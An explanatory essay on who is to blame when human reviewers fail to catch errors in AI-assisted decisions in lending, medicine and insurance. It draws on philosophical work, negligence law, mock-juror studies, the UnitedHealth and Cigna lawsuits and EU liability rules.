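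A loan officer with two minutes per file might confirm a model's refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. Nothing in the file looks odd. The officer can override the refusal, so they have control in a limited sense, but they have no more reason to override this refusal than any other they see that day, and could pick it out only by luck. The knowledge condition isn't met, so the officer isn't to blame for missing the error. The same conclusion follows from the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, because the officer lacks one of them, epistemic access.

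Ignorance excuses a person only if it isn't their own fault. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, but a payslip on page 14 of the file contradicts the income it used. An officer who had an hour and didn't open the file is to blame for not knowing. An officer who had two minutes and got as far as page 5 mostly isn't, because the bank set the time limit. An officer who saw the payslip but let the refusal stand to avoid writing the report required for an override is to blame, though the bank made the right choice harder than it needed to be.

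A harder case is the officer who knows that two minutes isn't enough. They can't tell which of their approvals are wrong, but they know some must be. If the applicant or a regulator takes their signature to mean that someone has properly checked the file, it is misleading every time. The officer could then be to blame for signing, even if they aren't to blame for any particular error. How much blame they deserve depends on what would happen if they refused to sign. An officer who would lose their job has a better excuse than one who never raised the problem.

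### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does, so if a reviewer isn't to blame, it doesn't follow that someone else is. Traditionally, the operator of a machine is responsible as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator what the machine will do.

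Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The building's owner never told it to leave him waiting. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either responsible, since neither had enough control over the lift. He also thought it unrealistic to expect people to give up such machines.

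He also thought human supervision was often impossible, either because the machine works too fast or because it has better information than its supervisor. The second reason applies to many reviewers. His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. Hospitals have since also used such systems to save the time of experts they already have.

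The argument is weaker for a credit model that stays fixed between updates. Its developer can test it on thousands of cases and learn roughly how often it is wrong. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they can't rule out any particular error. But people can be responsible for imposing a risk even when they can't predict whom it will harm. A bank that knows its model wrongly refuses 3% of applicants is responsible for deciding that 3% is acceptable and for what it offers the people it wrongly refuses.

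Matthias also mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. A law can require a company to pay even when no one is at fault. He noted that societies use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

He was right that a serious error can occur without anyone being to blame, but this can also happen without AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies have long had "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them is clearly at fault. They worry that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims may look for a scapegoat.

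### Elish's moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest the machine is often made the scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water. They shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but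 objects to explanations that blame only them.

She identifies a less obvious problem in her account of Air France 447. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that malfunctioned. AI providers can achieve something similar by requiring hospitals, in the instructions for use, to have a qualified person verify every output. Any error that gets through then looks like the hospital's failure to verify, even if nobody could have verified the output in the time available.

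In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had misclassified her, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the built-in emergency braking. Video showed the safety driver glancing down shortly before the crash, and the local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

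The driver could have watched the road, so she wasn't blameless. But Uber had given her a kind of monitoring job that people were known to do badly, and had removed a safeguard that might have stopped the car. How much blame someone deserves depends on what they could have seen and done, so calling them a moral crumple zone doesn't settle it.

Some operators escape blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the operators could not have known about the malfunction and that investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. That would make a triage nurse more exposed to blame than a loan officer, whose mistakes emerge slowly, if at all. But in the Horizon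 scandal, postmasters took the blame for years without any single dramatic accident. Elish studies how people perceive blame, particularly in the United States, so her cases can't show how courts usually divide liability.

### Tracking, tracing and earlier choices

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to prevent responsibility gaps by designing for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio had developed this idea with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven for autonomous weapons. One of its two conditions, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the reasons that matter morally in the situation. A credit model fails this condition if it refuses people because of where they live when the bank wants to judge their ability to repay, even if its predictions are accurate.

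The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This can fail even when everyone is competent. Suppose a vendor knows that its model is unreliable for seasonal workers but thinks only the bank is responsible for lending decisions. The bank's officer knows that they are responsible for the decision but has never heard of the weakness, so neither of them meets the condition.

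The conditions are vague about how well a system has to respond to reasons and whose reasons count. A bank could also satisfy tracing by having one well-informed manager, even if its officers kept approving files they couldn't judge. Still, tracing is useful because a bank can check who knows the model's weaknesses and whether that person thinks they have to act on them.

Under tracing, a person can also be blamed for an earlier choice that led to the failure. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but they are to blame for drinking when they knew they would drive. Similarly, a professional who accepts the job of reviewer might be responsible for whatever they miss, if they knew what the job involved and could have refused it or insisted on better conditions. A senior radiologist who agrees to supervise a system without asking how well it performs has little excuse, but a newly hired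 nurse who finds the system already in use has made no comparable choice.

The argument applies better to the manager who designs the job. At two minutes per file, an officer reviews 240 files in an eight-hour day, or 52,800 in a year of 220 working days. If the model is wrong in 3% of them and the officer catches 40% of the errors, the officer misses about 950 a year. The manager can predict that there will be hundreds of missed errors, though not which files they will be in. The manager also controls the time limit, the training and the choice of model.

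The manager is to blame for errors that a reasonable change, such as more time for complicated files, would have prevented, but not necessarily for all 950. If the bank's officers used to get 10% of decisions wrong without the model, adopting it may have been the right choice, and some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Applicants who received a wrong decision have still lost something, so the bank should give them a way to get it corrected.

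### Negligence

Courts ask a narrower question about responsibility than philosophers do. To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that a clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent clinician, and harmed them as a result, so a wrong decision isn't negligent in itself.

If a doctor follows wrong AI advice or rejects correct advice, the court has to ask whether a competent doctor would have seen a reason to decide differently. The answer may change as AI spreads. When few hospitals have a system, ignoring its warnings may be normal practice, but once most doctors rely on it, ignoring one without a good reason could fall below the standard of care.

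Others besides the doctor can be sued. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, though many US doctors aren't hospital employees. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying a system without testing it or giving staff too little time. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) considers it unresolved how clinicians, developers and institutions should share responsibility for an AI-assisted misdiagnosis.

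Gitau recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm AI recommendations before these enter a patient's record. This may make some clinicians stop and think, but it also produces written proof that they agreed, which a hospital or vendor could use to shift the blame onto them. The record ought to also show how much time the clinician had to review the recommendation, even if it was only ten seconds.

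### What mock jurors think

Jurors decide many US malpractice cases, and researchers have tested how a doctor's use of AI affects their judgement. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system. The system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every story, the doctor's decision harmed the patient.

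Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability compared with those who rejected it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care provided no similar protection. This partly contradicts the common fear that following unusual AI advice exposes doctors to lawsuits.

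In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) summarise the US evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable when they reject AI advice. This summary is simpler than the 2021 result, which depended on what the AI had recommended. Their own study concerns legal systems where court-appointed experts, rather than jurors, decide liability. Experts may be less impressed by AI advice, or more aware of how often it is right.

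Radiologists have the opposite problem when they miss something the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked over 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports the share who considered the radiologist liable in its article *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*.

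| What the radiologist missed | AI also missed it | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Bernstein warns that jurors could judge radiologists more harshly for missing something an AI system found than for missing it without AI. That reaction is partly reasonable, because a flag is evidence of an abnormality, and a radiologist who dismisses one has ignored more evidence than a radiologist who never had one. But jurors hear only about the mistakes. If a radiologist dismisses 1,000 flags and is right about 990 of them, jurors will hear about one of the other ten, and the radiologist may look careless.

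In the brain bleed case, the share of jurors who found the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they were told that half of the system's flags were false. It isn't obvious that this should help the radiologist, since a flagged patient still had an even chance of having a bleed. If 2% of patients had bleeds and a system flagged scans at random, about 98% of its flags would be false. Jurors may have taken 50% to mean that the AI was guessing, when a flag was actually a strong reason to look again.

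In a later experiment by the same team, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The error and the harm were the same in both cases. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* links this result to the earlier experiment. According to AJMC (2026), the results may not predict real outcomes, and a second review might not help when the AI misses the abnormality.

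A hospital might introduce a second look mainly to protect itself in court, but it may not help patients. Doctors who listened to heart sounds gained nothing from recording their own answer before seeing the AI's, although a jury might well have considered them more careful for doing so.

None of these participants sat on a real jury, and they read a short story instead of hearing days of testimony and opposing experts. Still, some clinicians already expect to take the blame. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, a psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". Other interviewees weren't sure whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable.

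### UnitedHealth and Cigna

In the best-known American lawsuits over automated insurance decisions, patients sued the company instead of the person who signed off. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say the company used the tool's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care too early. The news site STAT reported that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the tool set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, employees had very little room to disagree with the tool, even though they were formally free to do so.

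UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It called the tool a guide to what care a patient may need, and said it bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract go forward. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

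The lawsuit alleges that patients won over 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Those 18 patients should never have needed to appeal. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

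Cigna's PxDx, the system behind the 1.2-second reviews that ProPublica reported, checks whether the insurer covers a test for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody is denied treatment, because the review happens afterwards. Patients can still end up with the bill. Some of them sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. They argue, among other things, that their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary.

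Neither ruling decided whether the denials were wrong. Both cases raise the question of what an insurer promises when it says that a doctor will decide. Patients may do well with this argument, because they can make it without showing how the algorithm works. They need to show that the doctor had a smaller part in the decision than the insurer had promised.

### The EU's new liability rules

A European patient may be able to claim compensation from the AI system's provider without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

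Proving this about an AI system can be very hard for a patient. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a nurse should have caught the error. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

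The directive fits statistical errors poorly. If a triage system is 97% accurate, as its provider said, and this patient's case was among the 3% it gets wrong, the system may not be defective. A claim would be stronger if the provider had concealed that accuracy fell to 80% for older patients. A patient could also argue that a warning to check every output didn't make the product safe enough, because the provider should have foreseen that busy nurses would accept wrong answers.

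The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. If a credit model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person can't use the directive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue whoever was at fault. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that the fault had caused the AI's output. Bauer reports that the Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and has offered no replacement. The refused applicant has to rely on national law, data protection rules and whatever appeal the lender offers.

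### Does blame make reviewers more careful?

One reason to hold reviewers responsible is that it might make them check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using students in a flight simulator with an imperfect automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who didn't.

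In an experiment published in 1998, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also feel accountable already, so a reminder would add little.

The students had reliable gauges on the screen to check, so accountability could help by getting them to look. It can also help an officer who skips the payslips, but not one whose file contains no sign of the error. It also matters what reviewers have to account for. A bank that asks its officers to justify how many files they finish can hardly expect them to become more accurate.

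Blame may also change how suspicious reviewers are without making them better at recognising errors. Suppose a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan. A radiologist should then order the scan when the chance of cancer is above about 5%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer feel 200 times as bad, the radiologist will order one whenever the chance is above about 0.5%. Patients then get many more scans, most of them unnecessary.

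If jurors punish a miss more severely when the AI correctly flagged the problem, as the mock-juror results suggest, the legally safest policy for a radiologist is to act on every flag. Liability would then discourage radiologists from overriding the AI when it is wrong, which is part of their job. A hospital could counter this by recording a radiologist's reasons whenever they dismiss a flag, and by showing jurors how often such dismissals turned out to be right.

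Punishing reviewers by outcome also involves a lot of luck. The officer with 240 files a day misses about four errors daily. Most lead to no complaint, and one that does may be no more careless than the rest. A fairer test is whether the officer made the checks that time allowed.

### Bauer's model of promised damages

Penalties can also fall on the company that claims to provide oversight. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models a company that claims capable people review the AI-assisted expert work it sells, such as contract analysis. Clients can't check this claim, but the company can try to prove it by promising to pay a large sum if the work is wrong, since a company without capable reviewers would have to pay more often.

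The model assumes that a client can prove only some of the failures, that courts limit how much of the promised sum they will enforce, and that the company can't pay more than it has. Say a failure costs the client *v*, the client can prove it with probability *q*, and the company promises to pay *L*. On average, the client receives *q* × *L* per failure. To cover the loss, *L* must be at least *v*/*q*. If courts enforce at most *m* times the loss, the promise can work only if

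*m* ≥ 1/*q*.

If clients can prove only half of the failures, the promised payment for a €10,000 loss must be at least €20,000, and courts must be willing to enforce twice the loss. If courts enforce only the loss itself, no promise is sufficient unless clients can prove every failure. Using related AI models to do the work and to check it makes failures harder to prove, because both models may miss the same errors. If clients could otherwise prove 80% of failures but shared errors hide a quarter of those, the provable share *q* falls to 60%, and the promised multiple of the loss, *m*, must be at least 1.67.

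Bauer's main result is that a low limit on enforceable damages can sustain itself. English courts enforce agreed damages above the actual loss unless they are out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In the model, courts recognise an interest in real human backup only if clients are buying it, and clients pay for it only if sellers can prove it exists by promising large enough damages. If courts start by enforcing no more than the loss, sellers can't prove the backup exists, clients don't buy it, and courts see no reason to enforce more. A more generous limit can also sustain itself, but in the model it could collapse if insurers withdrew cover for long enough, and it wouldn't necessarily return when the cover did.

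In this model, a ceiling that is too low undermines oversight. The model doesn't include punishing reviewers, so it can't show that high penalties make them worse. It also isn't empirical evidence. Bauer chose its values to fit legal sources and earlier models instead of estimating them from real contracts, and he knows of no court that has recognised an interest of this kind. The model also assumes that better human backup rescues more failed work, but some reviewers in the experiments on AI advice made the results worse.

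### Dividing responsibility

Even when several parties contributed to an error, someone has to compensate the person it harmed. Who pays first affects what each party does to prevent the next error.

| Who pays first | What this encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Care with errors they can see | Reviewers control neither the model nor their workload, and few could pay |
| Deployer | Testing, reasonable caseloads and a better choice of system | The deployer may not know the model's weaknesses |
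| Provider | Better models and honest warnings | The provider doesn't control how the deployer uses them |
| Shared fund | Quick payment without proof of fault | Members have little reason to improve unless their contributions reflect their record |

The example of the bank whose officer misses 950 errors a year supports the second option. Suppose each missed error costs an applicant €500. If the bank hires a second officer for €70,000 a year, each file gets four minutes, and the detection rate rises from 40% to 55% without any more false overrides. The two officers then miss about 240 fewer errors a year, which saves applicants about €119,000. The bank will hire the second officer if it has to compensate applicants, but it will save the €70,000 if it can blame the first officer for every missed error.

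The deployer should normally pay the affected person first, and recover the money from the provider when the cause was a defect or a weakness that the provider concealed. Reviewers should answer for ignoring a sign they saw, or for skipping a check they had time to make. They should also be able to report, without risking their jobs, that they can't do the review as designed, after which a manager can't claim not to have known about the problem.

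Settling liability by contract works less well for small deployers. A large bank can demand test results and negotiate who pays for a defect, but a rural clinic usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. If that contract excludes the vendor's liability, the clinic may have to pay for errors that it could neither detect nor prevent. Lawmakers could limit such exclusions or require vendors to contribute to a fund that covers small clinics. Either measure would probably raise the price of the system, and some clinics might then go without it.
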